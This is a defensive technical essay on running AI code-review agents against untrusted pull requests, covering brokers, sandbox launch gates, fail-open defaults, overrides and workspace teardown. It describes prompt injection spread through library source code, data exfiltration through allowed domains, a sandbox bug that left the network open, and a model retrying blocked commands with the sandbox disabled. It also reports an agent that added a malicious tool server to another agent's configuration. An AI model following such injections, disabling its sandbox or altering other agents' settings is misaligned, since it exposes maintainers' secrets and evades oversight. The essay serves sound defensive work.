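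The risk in Codex cloud depends on which version of the code is on disk when the scripts run. If a task starts in a fresh container on the contributor's branch, installing packages may run the contributor's code with open internet access and the secrets present. Codex can also reuse a saved container for up to 12 hours. The setup script for that container ran earlier on the default branch, which is much safer. But Codex then switches to the task's branch and runs an optional maintenance script, typically to update dependencies. OpenAI lists this step before the one that applies the agent's network settings, so a contributor's install script could apparently still reach the internet. OpenAI's description is less clear about whether the install script could also read the secrets.

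If the contributor's code runs during setup, it can alter the compiler or the test program. The snapshot then preserves the altered version, and every later run starts from it. Anthropic's procedure therefore fits best where the operator already trusts the target enough to build it. For a stranger's code, the snapshot should contain only the base branch and its dependencies.

The library's simplest protection is to skip the build. An agent can review most changes by reading them. Anthropic reports that several teams, including its own, have found vulnerabilities effectively from source code alone, though they then need more time to confirm the findings. If the maintainers want test results, they can separate downloading from building. The pre-step downloads the dependencies listed on the base branch without running their install scripts, and a sandbox without network access or secrets then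 builds the contributor's version. This won't work when the pull request adds a dependency, but a maintainer could handle those cases by hand.

GitHub's documentation describes another arrangement with two workflows. The first runs the contributor's code under the restricted `pull_request` trigger, without access to secrets, and saves the results as a file. The second, which is privileged, reads the file and posts a comment. GitHub stresses that the second workflow must treat the file as untrusted, since the contributor's code may have written anything into it, including false test results.

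### Hostile text in a prepared folder

A folder that has passed every check can still contain a prompt injection. The checks establish where the files came from, that they haven't changed, and that they can't redirect a program to other paths, but not what a model will do after reading them. Anthropic makes the same distinction for connectors, the components that link an agent to outside services. A thoroughly audited GitHub connector may still deliver a README file that contains an attack.

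Prompt injection can still work after the pre-step removes instruction files. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on agents that were checking third-party libraries for security problems. The attack spread injections across a library's source code and needed no configuration files, hooks or plugins. It worked against Claude Code and Codex in modes where an automatic reviewer approves the agent's actions. The pre-step can't filter out the source code because the agent has to read it to check the library.

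Removing comments from the code, where it is easy to put instructions, would not stop injection, because an attacker can also put text into variable names, error messages and test data. It would also make the reviewer miss cases where the comments contradict the code. The preparation mainly limits the damage an injected agent can do. The library's agent could still write a misleading review, but it would have no access to a token and nowhere to upload one.

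### Fetching through a broker

The orchestrator can't always know in advance what material the agent will need. An agent reviewing a change may find that the change refers to an old issue or relies on a new feature of another package. The orchestrator can handle occasional requests for such material without giving the agent network access. The agent ends its attempt with a list of what it needs, and the orchestrator fetches the items and starts a new attempt. This is slow, and it becomes impractical if each fetched item leads to another request.

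A broker is a trusted program that fetches material for the agent while it runs. The agent sends a request, and the broker decides whether to allow it, adds any credential needed and returns the result. GitHub's gateway works roughly like this for repository content. OpenAI recommends a credential broker for third-party services, so that secrets go into approved requests without entering the agent's environment.

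By default, Codex takes web search results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of loading the live pages. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says this reduces exposure to prompt injections in arbitrary live content, but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. Using the index should also make data theft harder, since searching it doesn't contact the attacker's server.

How much a broker helps depends on what the agent can request. Codex offers a preset allowlist of common dependency sources, including GitHub and several package registries. The security company PromptArmor reports that the preset leaves several ways to send data out and that attacks researchers have demonstrated still work. PromptArmor sells protection against such problems, but the weakness is easy to see, since anyone can open an account on many of the listed sites. OpenAI lets users allow only requests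 meant for reading. This stops ordinary uploads, but the address in a read request can still carry some data.

In the Cowork theft, Anthropic's proxy likewise allowed an upload because Anthropic's own domain was on the list. Anthropic concluded, according to the news site Forkast, that every function an agent can reach through an allowed domain is open to attack. A broker that checks only the domain has the same weakness, and may make matters worse by attaching a valid credential to the attacker's request.

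The library's broker could avoid most of this by accepting only an issue number. It would look up that issue in the library's own repository, apply the same size limits as the pre-step and return the text. The agent then couldn't choose the server or the account, and it would have almost no room to hide data in a request. An old issue may still contain an injection, and the issue's author can edit it at any time, so the broker should also add a hash of each text it returns to the manifest.

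## Refusing to launch when a safeguard is missing

The prepared folder may still contain a prompt injection, so the library relies on the sandbox to limit what a hijacked agent can do. Before the agent starts, the launch gate must verify that the sandbox will enforce those limits.

### Configured, present or working

A safeguard is configured if the settings call for it, present if its software is installed or running, and working if it blocks what it is supposed to block.

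Settings are the easiest thing to check. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers, has a guide to isolating agents with gVisor, which puts a second, simplified kernel between a program and the machine's real one. In the guide's validation step, the operator waits until the sandbox is marked ready, then reads the runtime's name from the container's specification. This confirms that the operator requested gVisor, but it doesn't test whether gVisor blocks what it should.

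A check for installed software can also pass on a machine where the sandbox can't start. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs bubblewrap, a program that gives other programs a restricted view of the machine. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the default security policy in Ubuntu 24.04 and later stops bubblewrap from creating the isolation it needs.

A sandbox can start and still not work, as a bug in Anthropic's sandbox runtime showed. The runtime, which provides the isolation for Claude Code's sandbox, takes a list of allowed domains, and its documentation said that an empty list would block all network access. Miggo's *CVE-2025-66479* traces the bug to one line of code. The runtime started its network proxy only if the list had at least one entry, which was reasonable because an empty list left the proxy nothing to let through. But it used the same true-or-false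 value to decide whether to restrict the network at all. An empty list made the value false, so the sandbox started with an open network. The fix separated the two decisions.

An operator who deleted the last allowed domain to tighten the policy would therefore have removed the restriction. A settings check would have passed, because the settings specified the strictest policy, and so would a check that the sandbox was running. A test of the file restrictions would presumably have passed too, since the bug affected only the network. Trying to contact a forbidden server would have exposed the problem immediately.

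Anthropic fixed the bug on 26 November 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. The public advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), followed on 4 December. *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the bug's severity at 1.8 out of 10. That seems too low for a pipeline that runs agents on untrusted files and relies on the empty list to keep its secrets from leaking.

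A safeguard can also work and still leave part of the agent uncovered. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands and the processes they start. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that the agent's file tools run outside this sandbox under separate permission rules, and that tool servers and hooks run on the host without restriction. A shell test could therefore fail to read a credential file that the agent's file-reading tool can still open. For runs without permission prompts, Anthropic says to put the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. This puts the shell and the file tools behind the same outer boundary.

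Tools that run on the model provider's servers are harder to cover. METR's *Hardening high risk evals*, written for users of its platform for testing AI models, warns that a sandbox's network rules do not govern a provider's web search or code execution. METR says to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access. A test inside the sandbox can't detect this access because the traffic starts on the provider's machines. With a strict setting on, METR's platform rejects some model requests, including those that use the provider's web search. The library could apply a similar rule in the proxy that holds its model key.

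### A launch gate in pseudocode

The gate below creates the sandbox and tries actions inside it. The agent starts only if every result matches what the operator expects.

```
launch(pull_request):
    require SETTINGS match the approved settings
    box = create_sandbox(SETTINGS)

    # Run outside the sandbox
    require test_server answers
    require decoy_credential is readable

    # Run inside the sandbox, as the agent's user
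    tests = [
        (contact model_proxy,       ALLOWED),
        (contact test_server,       BLOCKED),
        (write to scratch_folder,   ALLOWED),
        (write to protected_file,   BLOCKED),
        (read sample_file,          ALLOWED),
        (read decoy_credential,     BLOCKED),
    ]
    for (action, expected) in tests:
        require box.try(action, time_limit) == expected

    copy prepared_folder into box
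    start_agent(box)          # the first call to the model

require condition:
    if condition is not definitely true:    # false, error or unknown
        destroy the sandbox, if it exists
        send the pull request to a maintainer
        stop
```

The tests have to run in the sandbox the agent will use, under the same user account and with the same environment variables. On GitHub's hosted service, a gate in a separate job would test a different machine from the one the agent runs on.

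A test that expects an action to fail can pass for the wrong reason. Suppose the gate tries to contact the forbidden test server with a program that isn't installed in the container, or while the server is down. The command fails, and a script that checks only for failure records that the sandbox blocked it. The gate therefore pairs each forbidden action with a permitted one that uses the same program. If the program can reach the model proxy but not the test server, and the test server answers requests from outside the sandbox, the sandbox probably blocked the connection.

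The gate should also judge each test by its effects. Some firewalls discard forbidden traffic without replying, so a successful block may look like a timeout. The operator can run the test server and put a random value in each request. If the server receives that value, the network is open, whatever the program inside the sandbox reported. The orchestrator can also check from outside the sandbox whether the protected file has changed.

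The network test should try the server's IP address as well as its name, because a failed name lookup would otherwise look like a blocked connection. It should also try connecting directly, ignoring the proxy settings, because an attacker's program would ignore them too.

The decoy credential is a worthless random value stored where a real key might be. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands read most of the computer, and Anthropic notes that this includes the usual files for cloud credentials and login keys. A gate that checks for access to a decoy in one of those places would prevent the launch until the operator blocked that access.

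These tests sample the sandbox's behaviour and can't prove that every forbidden route is closed. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* says that the built-in proxy decides by the hostname a program supplies, without inspecting encrypted traffic. A program may therefore be able to name an allowed host and reach a different one behind it (domain fronting). The gate would still pass, because the sandbox would block an ordinary request to the test server. This gap matters much less if the sandbox can connect only to the model proxy.

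*Locked-down defences*, the documentation of an open-source sandbox for Claude Code, pairs most of its defences with numbered checks. The checks vary in strength. The check that Claude is inside the sandbox relies on an environment variable, so it shows only that something set the variable. Another check confirms that the process has no special system privileges.

The project's network jail, which keeps the agent away from internal machines, has no pass-or-fail check. The documentation argues that a fault in the jail would make Claude fail on first use. That is true if the fault cuts the connection to the model, but if it only stopped the jail from blocking internal addresses, Claude would work normally and nobody would notice.

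### Validating the container's settings

The gate checks the settings before it creates the container, because the tests cover only the routes the designer thought of and one bad setting can open many routes at once. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes the lack of this check in OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects language models to a computer's shell, files and messaging services. Researchers and users filed 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, of which 39 concerned the container boundary.

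OpenClaw ran agents' commands in Docker containers and passed a set of configuration fields to Docker without checking them. One field listed the host's files and folders to make available inside the container. If that list included Docker's control socket, a program in the container could use it to start a new container with full access to the host's files. Other fields could put the container on the host's own network or turn off kernel protections.

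The code treated the configuration as if a trusted operator had written it. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that a malicious plugin, an altered file, or an agent able to write to the configuration store could also supply its values. They conclude that OpenClaw's isolation came entirely from Docker's defaults, since OpenClaw did nothing to stop a configuration from switching them off.

The fix added 691 lines and removed six, mainly to add a module that rejects dangerous host paths before Docker starts the container. The module also rejects their parent folders, because sharing the folder that contains the control socket exposes the socket too. Before comparing paths, it removes parent-folder references (`..`) and follows symbolic links where necessary. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend requiring this validation at creation, denying network access by default, and providing no way to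 disable the kernel protections.

A list of forbidden paths lets through anything missing from it, a weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder identified. The list that Suwansathit and colleagues print covers system folders and the administrator's home folder but omits ordinary users' home folders, where login keys are often stored. OpenClaw needs some flexibility because its users run it for many purposes. But the library runs the same job every time, so its gate can refuse any configuration that doesn't exactly match the one approved.

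Validation and testing catch different faults. In the sandbox runtime bug, the settings were correct but the software misapplied them, so only a test would have caught it. Validation would catch a shared Docker control socket, which might not affect any of the tests in the pseudocode.

### Keeping the gate out of the attacker's reach

A gate is useless if the contributor or the agent can change its tests, settings or result. Claude Code reads settings from several places, including the project folder. It ignores local values for on-or-off settings that an administrator has fixed centrally, but it merges lists, so a project file can add to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. Administrators can lock the lists of network domains and readable paths, but not the list of excluded commands. Anthropic describes adding commands to this list as a way for developers to widen their employer's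 policy. If the agent starts in a folder containing a contributor's version of the settings file, the contributor could presumably do the same.

The library avoids this by keeping the contributor's settings files out of the folder where the agent program starts. GitHub similarly protects its Copilot cloud agent, which works on coding tasks in the background. According to GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*, the file that defines the agent's setup steps takes effect only when it is on the project's default branch.

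The agent also shouldn't be able to switch off its own sandbox. When a command fails because of Claude Code's sandbox, the model may retry it with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter. The retry goes through the normal permission process, which is a reasonable protection when someone is at the keyboard, but in an unattended run a broad permission rule might approve the retry automatically. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` makes Claude Code ignore the parameter.

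An earlier attempt can also tamper with the gate. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session with write access to certain configuration files can leave behind hooks or permission rules that take effect outside the sandbox the next time someone starts Claude Code. The gate's code and settings therefore belong where no attempt can write to them.

If one program runs the tests and another starts the agent, the approval passed between them also needs protection. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) describes a pipeline that one person runs for six software projects, which uses signed receipts to prove that an agent's finished work has passed its checks. The checks run on a trusted host outside the agent's sandbox, where the agent can't read the signing key. Each receipt records the repository, the starting commit, and hashes of the code and the environment, and expires within an hour. In trials,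 the pipeline rejected receipts with altered content, a different environment, or a changed code tree.

A launch approval could use the same format, so that nobody could reuse Monday's approval for Tuesday's run in a different sandbox. Hua's evidence is preliminary because he built, operated and evaluated the system himself. He also acknowledges that checking and publication share a virtual machine and a user account, which weakens the separation between them.

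### When a safeguard fails during a run

A safeguard can pass every test at launch and stop working later, while the agent is still running. If a proxy is the container's only route to the network, a proxy crash cuts off the agent's network access.

Some protections don't fail closed. A firewall made of rules on the host, for example, may leave the network open if another program deletes the rules. For these protections, the orchestrator can repeat the launch tests at intervals and stop the agent unless every test passes. It shouldn't wait for an alarm, because whatever broke the safeguard may have broken the alarm too. Even with tests every 30 seconds, an agent could have up to 30 seconds of open network access, which is more than enough time to send out a stolen key.

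When a test fails, the orchestrator should freeze or kill the whole container from outside. Asking the agent to stop isn't enough, because it may already be following an attacker's instructions. The orchestrator then revokes any temporary credentials and withholds the review. The review might be sound, but the maintainers can't tell whether the agent wrote it before or after the failure. After recording what happened, the orchestrator destroys the workspace.

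The orchestrator can also crash and lose track of a run. When Hua's pipeline restarts, it marks such a run as "unknown" so that nobody mistakes it for a success. The library should treat an unknown run like a failed one and put any new attempt through the whole gate.

Some protections apply only to what exists at launch. On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox runtime builds its list of automatically protected files once, when it starts. Anthropic says the list doesn't cover files created later in the session, such as those in a newly cloned repository. A launch test on the project's own files would pass, even though the agent could alter the same kinds of files in the clone.

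### What existing products do by default

Claude Code's built-in sandbox fails open by default. If the software it depends on is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. A developer may see the warning, but in an unattended job it may go unnoticed in a log. Operators can make Claude Code refuse to start instead by setting `failIfUnavailable` to true.

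The separate sandbox runtime is stricter and won't start if its settings file is empty, unreadable or invalid. If the default file is missing, the runtime starts with no network access and permission to write to only a few folders. Anthropic cautions, "Don't take a clean start as proof your settings loaded." An operator would probably notice the missing file, since Claude Code couldn't reach its model without network access.

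GitHub chose to fail open for Copilot's setup steps. It announced in *Copilot coding agent* in July 2025 that the agent would start working even if a custom step failed, so that teams "aren't blocked". The wording suggests that a failed step had previously prevented the agent from starting. According to the current documentation, Copilot still skips the remaining steps after a failure and starts work with whatever is in place.

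If any step in Copilot's setup file fails, Copilot skips the remaining steps and starts anyway. This is sensible when the failed step would have installed a code formatter, but dangerous when it would have installed a safeguard. Maintainers therefore can't use a failing test in the setup file to block a launch. The same problem affects Copilot's code review, which uses the same setup file by default. By contrast, OpenAI's hosted service for agent developers doesn't start the agent if a setup command fails.

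Copilot does refuse to launch in one case. Its built-in firewall doesn't work on runners that customers host themselves, so GitHub blocks the agent there until someone turns the firewall off. GitHub tells customers to set up their own network controls first, but it doesn't describe any check that they have. A hurried administrator might disable the firewall to unblock the agent without setting up any other controls.

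Anthropic's reference harness for finding vulnerabilities bases its sandbox requirement on the risk of each task. Several of its functions only read and write files, so Anthropic considers them safe to run without a sandbox if a person approves each action. The automatic pipeline runs the target's code, so it refuses to start outside a gVisor sandbox unless the operator explicitly overrides the check.

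GitHub's *Security Best Practices* describes a strict mode for GitHub Agentic Workflows in which the compiler refuses workflows that give the agent write permissions or allow it to contact any domain. This catches dangerous configurations early, but it can't ensure that the firewall will start properly when the workflow runs. The compiler also adds checks that run at launch. Besides the role check, one of these by default stops a workflow triggered by `pull_request` from running for forks. Another looks up whether the repository is public when a custom GitHub token is used, and if the lookup fails, it applies the stricter rules for public repositories.

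| System and fault | Default response | How operators change it | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: sandbox can't start | Warns and runs commands without it | Set `failIfUnavailable` to refuse | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Sandbox runtime: invalid settings file | Refuses to start | Correct the file | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Copilot cloud agent: setup step fails | Skips remaining steps and starts | No option described | GitHub, August 2026 |
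| Anthropic's harness: no gVisor sandbox | Refuses to run the pipeline | Explicit override | Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Agentic Workflows: pull request from a fork | Doesn't run | List the permitted forks | GitHub, February 2026 |
| *Locked-down defences*: part of the network jail missing | Refuses to launch Claude | Environment variable or configuration file | *Locked-down defences*, June 2026 |

The products that fail open serve developers who want to keep working and can often see a warning. The two Anthropic tools that refuse to launch are meant for more dangerous tasks or for isolating a whole process. An operator who moves a developer tool into an unattended pipeline also inherits its fail-open default, which may no longer suit the risk.

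### What refusal costs

Suppose the review service handles 10,000 pull requests and a safeguard is missing in 0.5% of its runs. A gate that fails closed refuses those 50 runs, which would otherwise go ahead without the safeguard.

If a maintainer spends 15 minutes on each refused pull request, the 50 refusals take 12.5 hours. Suppose instead that the 50 runs go ahead unprotected, that one pull request in 1,000 is hostile, and that a hostile one succeeds 10% of the time when the safeguard is missing. If the faults happen at random, these runs produce an average of 50 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.005, successful attacks. On these numbers, refusing saves time only if a successful attack would create more than 2,500 hours of work.

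For a small internal tool, failing open might then be the better choice. But if an attacker used a stolen token to alter a popular library, its users could easily lose more than 2,500 hours, since every project that installs the altered version has to investigate.

The calculation changes if attackers can cause the fault. All 10 hostile pull requests among the 10,000 would then run without the safeguard, and on average one would succeed. The gate refuses about 60 runs, which loses 15 hours, so refusing is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than about 15 hours' worth of damage.

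The tests can also be wrong. If each of the six tests in the pseudocode fails by mistake once in 1,000 runs, about 0.6% of runs fail at least one of them, which adds around 60 refusals per 10,000 runs. Scanners that block whatever they can't clear similarly block some harmless material.

An automatic retry would remove most mistaken refusals but make the gate less strict. Suppose a faulty firewall lets half of all connections through. A single network test has a 50% chance of missing the fault, and allowing one retry after a failure raises that chance to 75%. If the library allows retries, it should allow only one, in a newly built sandbox, and the orchestrator should report the first failure even if the retry passes.

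Refusing to launch can be worse than running without the safeguard if the agent does urgent protective work. If it sorts incoming security alerts, for example, stopping it may give an intruder more time. The operator then needs a fallback, such as a person on call or a model without tools. Running without the safeguard is worse when the agent has access to valuable credentials or can do something irreversible, such as publishing a package.

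### Refusals that an attacker provokes

The order of steps in the pseudocode makes it harder for an attacker to halt reviews by provoking refusals. The gate builds and tests the sandbox before copying in the contributor's folder, so nothing in a pull request can directly affect the tests. An oversized pull request fails the size check in the pre-step, which blocks only that pull request's review.

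A contributor could still open hundreds of pull requests and exhaust a shared resource, such as disk space or available runners. Limits for each contributor help, though an attacker can create more accounts. The maintainers could also put new contributors in a separate queue, so a flood there doesn't delay people they already know.

The orchestrator should distinguish a problem with one pull request from a problem with the runner. When a network check fails, Hua's pipeline records the reason and takes only the affected network path out of use. If several unrelated pull requests fail the same test on one runner, the library's orchestrator could likewise take that runner out of service and alert a maintainer.

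An attacker may gain little from a single refusal, because a person then reads the suspicious change. Repeated refusals are more useful, since tired maintainers may respond by turning the gate off.

### Overrides that become routine

Nearly every gate in these products has an override, and people may come to use it without thinking, much as Claude Code's users came to pay less attention to permission requests. An override flag in a workflow file may be worse because, once added, it applies to every later run. Someone who adds it during an outage can easily forget to remove it.

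Removing the override probably wouldn't help, since maintainers who can edit the workflow can also delete the gate. A narrow override gives them a safer option in an emergency. It should cover one named safeguard for one attempt and record who approved it and why. The orchestrator can also withhold credentials from that attempt, so that less is exposed without the safeguard. In *Locked-down defences*, an environment variable can turn off the network jail for a single session, and a configuration file can turn it off for all sessions. The variable is better in an emergency because it doesn't persist.

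An override can also expire. GitHub lets maintainers give an entire agentic workflow an expiry date, for example seven days after compilation. If an override expired the same way, maintainers would have to decide whether they still needed it.

Some overrides become routine because the default doesn't fit the job. A library's maintainers have to permit forks from the first day if they use GitHub Agentic Workflows to review outside contributions. That setting belongs in the normal configuration, where they can choose other safeguards to go with it. If they need an override every week, they should repair the safeguard or redesign the check, because the check no longer stops the runs it was built to stop.

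## Destroying the workspace after each attempt

A hijacked agent can do harm without breaking any safeguard. The sandbox has to let it write somewhere, such as a scratch folder, and an attacker can leave something there for the next review. The launch gate may miss it, because the gate tests whether the sandbox works and doesn't inspect every file inside. The library's orchestrator therefore destroys the workspace after every attempt, even one that fails or crashes. Like NIST's non-persistence control, this works even if nobody has noticed the attack.

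### What can survive a run

On a machine that the library reuses, an attacker's content could survive in at least nine places.

| Where it survives | What an attacker could leave | How the next run picks it up |
|---|---|---|
| Working files | An altered script or test | A command in the same folder reads or runs it |
| Repository configuration and hooks | A hook, or a Git setting that names a program | Git starts the program during an ordinary command |
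| Instruction files | False operator guidance | The agent program loads it at start-up |
| Dependency and build caches | An altered package or build result | The next install or build uses the stored copy |
| Background processes | A program that waits for the next job | It is already running when the job starts |
| Container volumes | Any file | The next container mounts the same volume |
| Agent memory | A false note | The agent program adds it to the model's context |
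| Other agents' configuration | An extra tool server or permission rule | The other agent loads it at its next start |
| Unexpired tokens | A copy on the disk or on the attacker's server | A leftover program, or the attacker, uses it until it expires |

The earlier protections cover only part of what an attempt can leave behind. For example, the pre-step removes instruction files from the contributor's folder, but some agent programs also load one from the user's home folder, which the pre-step doesn't check. LinuxSecurity adds that persistent runners may retain shell histories and environment variables, either of which can contain keys.

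A surviving process is especially dangerous because it can act during the next attempt. It could alter a file just after the orchestrator checks the file's hash. It could also read secrets that the next job passes as command-line arguments, because other programs on the machine can usually see them.

Destroying the machine that ran an attack doesn't protect other jobs that download a cache entry the attack poisoned. GitHub's *Secure use* warns that workflows with privileged triggers share the main branch's cache. A researcher described this attack route in the build pipeline of Cline, an open-source coding agent.

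An agent can also change another agent's configuration. In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) tested security tools on several coding agents. In one test without a sandbox, he asked Pi, a minimal open-source agent program with no built-in support for tool servers, to install a malicious one. Pi searched the disk, found a copy of Claude Code and added the server to Claude Code's configuration. Wiping Pi's folder would have left the server in that configuration. Gore saw this only once and had not designed the test to look for it, so nobody knows how common it is. He notes that a sandbox can prevent it by limiting which folders the agent can reach.

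According to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, the token that GitHub creates for a job expires when the job ends. Other tokens last for a fixed time, such as the one-hour token that older GitHub documentation describes for downloading private workflow components. If the job takes ten minutes, a stolen copy of that token still works for 50 minutes after the job ends. Expiry at the end of the job is better, but a prepared attacker's server can use a stolen token within fractions of a second, while the job is still running.

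### Why a retry needs a new workspace

If an operator destroys the workspace only once a day, or only after the service has finished with a pull request, a retry can start in the folder that the failed attempt left behind.

Failed attempts are more likely than others to leave something harmful in the workspace. Suppose that 1% of attempts contaminate the workspace, and that 20% of these crash, compared with 2% of clean attempts. Out of 10,000 attempts, 20 contaminated and 198 clean ones would crash, so about 9% of crashed attempts would leave a contaminated workspace, nine times the overall rate. These percentages are invented, but the contamination rate should be higher among crashed attempts whenever hostile input makes a crash more likely.

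A job that cleans up in its last step can also leave the workspace intact if the machine freezes or loses power before then. GitHub Actions can run a cleanup step after an earlier step has failed, but only while the machine still works. An attacker can exploit this by having the agent plant an altered test script and then exhaust the machine's memory. If the orchestrator retries in the same folder, the second agent might ignore the injected instruction but still run the altered script when it runs the tests.

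*Using GitHub-hosted runners* explains that GitHub provisions a new virtual machine for each job, but all the steps within a job share its file system. A retry loop inside one job therefore reuses the old files, even on a hosted runner. The library has to start each retry as a new job or in a new container within the same job. In both cases, the orchestrator should copy the contributor's files from the pre-step's original, which no agent could write to.

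The second agent still reads the same hostile text, but the attacker gets no help from the first attempt.

### Cleaning in place or starting from a fixed image

Cleaning a workspace in place means removing what the last attempt added and undoing what it changed. On a reused runner, `actions/checkout` by default deletes files that Git doesn't track and restores the tracked ones. But it doesn't clean the `.git` folder, which holds the hooks and the repository's settings, or anything elsewhere on the machine.

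Cleaning the workspace with Git may not be safe. Git reads the repository's settings before it restores files, and some settings name a program for Git to run. If an attacker has changed those settings, cleaning the folder can run the attacker's program.

To clean a workspace in place, the operator has to know every place an attacker could have changed. Starting each attempt from a fixed image avoids this. The image is a saved copy of the operating system, tools and dependencies, and each attempt writes its changes to a temporary layer on top. The orchestrator then deletes the whole layer without working out what is in it. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, since nothing survives unless the operator has chosen to keep it.

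Leftover state can also distort results when there is no attacker. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a test for the website generator Jekyll that failed about a third of the time. A bug kept the test from loading a plugin it needed, so it passed only when an earlier test had loaded the plugin into memory. That happened within one test run, but files left in a reused workspace could hide a contributor's mistake in the same way.

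The fixed image needs its own protection, because every attempt would inherit any change to it. A trusted job should build it from the base branch, and the orchestrator should select it by hash so that nobody can swap in another version under the same name. The image also goes out of date. According to GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines*, operators can turn off automatic updates of the runner software, which is useful with a fixed image, but they must then install each new version within 30 days or GitHub will stop sending them jobs. The library would need to rebuild its image at least every 30 days, and sooner after a serious security fix.

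### The order of teardown

The orchestrator runs the teardown from outside the sandbox, where the agent can't interfere with it. It marks the runner "in use" before the agent starts and "free" only after confirming that the workspace is gone.

```
teardown(attempt):
    kill every process in attempt.box

    if attempt finished and every safeguard held:
        review = read "review.json" from attempt.box
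                 (at most 64 KB, no links)
        discard review unless it has the expected format

    revoke every token issued for attempt
    delete attempt.box with its disk and volumes

    require no process, disk or volume of attempt remains
    require every revoked token is refused
    mark the runner as "free"

require condition:
    if condition is not definitely true:    # false, error or unknown
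        leave the runner marked "in use"
        alert a maintainer
        stop
```

The orchestrator should stop all processes first, because a running program can change the output while the orchestrator reads it or create new files during the deletion. Tan and colleagues saw this kind of interference without any malicious code in a build of Thunderbird's Android app, where one part of the build was still writing to a folder while another tried to delete it, and the deletion often failed. The same command failed in five of seven runs in ordinary containers, so the sandbox hadn't caused the problem. The orchestrator should stop the whole container or virtual machine at once, because killing programs one by one gives a hostile program time to start copies of itself.

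The orchestrator then collects the review by reading one file with a fixed name. It refuses links and stops at a size limit. The format might allow only a list of comments, each with a file name from the pull request, a line number and plain text. Copying the agent's whole output folder would let the attacker's scripts, settings and links survive the teardown.

The comment also remains after the workspace is destroyed. If the contributor pushes a new version and the pre-step includes earlier comments, the next agent receives the hijacked agent's review as input. The pre-step should leave out the service's own comments, or at least treat them as untrusted.

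If tokens are revoked before the disk is deleted, any left behind by a failed deletion will no longer work. However, an attacker may already have copied them out of the sandbox, so collection must have a short time limit. If a safeguard fails, the orchestrator skips collection.

An error in collecting the review mustn't stop the later steps. Otherwise, an attacker could keep the workspace alive by writing a malformed file.

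To confirm the teardown, the orchestrator queries the container software for anything that still has the attempt's label, and makes a request with each revoked token, which should be refused. A request could also fail because the service is down, so the orchestrator repeats it with a token that should work, much as the launch gate pairs forbidden actions with permitted ones.

If the orchestrator crashes during the teardown, the runner is still marked "in use". After a restart, the orchestrator repeats the teardown before it starts a new attempt. A runner that can't complete the teardown stays out of service. If it was the library's only runner, new jobs wait in the queue and, according to GitHub, fail after 24 hours. The maintainers then review those pull requests by hand.

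### How contamination adds up

Suppose each run has a 1% chance of leaving lasting contamination. If all runs share a workspace, run number k is clean only if none of the first k runs contaminated the workspace, which has probability 0.99ᵏ. The expected number of contaminated runs among the first 100 is the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵏ from k = 1 to 100, which equals 100 − 99 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 37. If the orchestrator replaces the workspace after every run, the expected number is 100 × 0.01, or 1. Both figures include the run in which the attack first happens.

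The number of contaminated runs varies widely around the average of 37. There is about a 37% chance that all 100 runs stay clean, but if contamination occurs, it affects 59 runs on average because nothing removes it.

| What happens to the workspace | Expected contaminated runs in 100 |
|---|---|
| All runs share it | 37 |
| The orchestrator replaces it after every 10 runs | 5.3 |
| The orchestrator replaces it after every run | 1 |
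| As above, but replacement fails half the time, at random, and runs continue | 2 |
| As above, but every contaminated run blocks replacement and runs continue | 37 |

Random teardown failures do little damage, since contamination rarely survives several replacements in a row. But if attackers can block the teardown, it is as bad as having none. An attacker who can write to the workspace will presumably try to block it, or hide the contamination somewhere the cleanup misses. This is the main reason to refuse the next attempt when destruction fails. With that rule, the attacker can put a runner out of service but can't reach the next contributor's review.

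These figures are based on the assumptions that every run has the same, independent chance of contamination, that contamination affects every later run in the same workspace, and that the fixed image and any shared stores are clean. Real attacks come in clusters, such as when one person sends ten hostile pull requests in a row, and some contaminated runs do no harm.

The case for teardown doesn't depend on the 1% rate, which is only an illustration. At a rate of 0.01%, the expected numbers are about 0.5 with a shared workspace and 0.01 with teardown. That is a reduction by a factor of 50, compared with 37 at the 1% rate. Teardown can't lower the remaining 0.01, because it doesn't protect the run that reads the hostile pull request.

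### Single-use machines at GitHub

GitHub's hosted service removes each job's virtual machine when the job finishes, so the maintainers have little cleanup to do themselves. Single-CPU runners are an exception, because GitHub runs them in containers on a shared virtual machine. Contamination there would have to escape the container to reach another job.

*Secure use* claims there is "no way to persistently compromise" the hosted environment. This is reasonable for the machine itself, but caches, posted comments and stolen tokens exist outside it.

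Machines that a project hosts itself aren't guaranteed to start each job clean. GitHub's *Self-hosted runners* lists not needing a clean instance for every job as one of their features. *Secure use* warns that untrusted code can compromise them persistently, and says public repositories should almost never use them. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, tells projects that use them anyway to destroy the environment after each job.

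GitHub's `--ephemeral` option only removes the runner from GitHub's list after one job, so the operator has to write the automation that wipes the machine. LinuxSecurity says that the environment "is destroyed automatically" and recommends the option as a way to enforce this. An operator who followed that advice on an ordinary Linux machine could register the same machine again for the next job, with all its files still there. If the wiping script waits for GitHub to remove the runner, a machine that crashes halfway through a job may never trigger it, so the script should also run after a time limit.

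An ephemeral runner receives only one job, which avoids a timing problem with persistent runners. GitHub can't always guarantee that it won't assign a persistent runner a new job while the machine is shutting down, and *Secure use* warns that destroying a self-hosted runner after each job may therefore protect less than operators expect.

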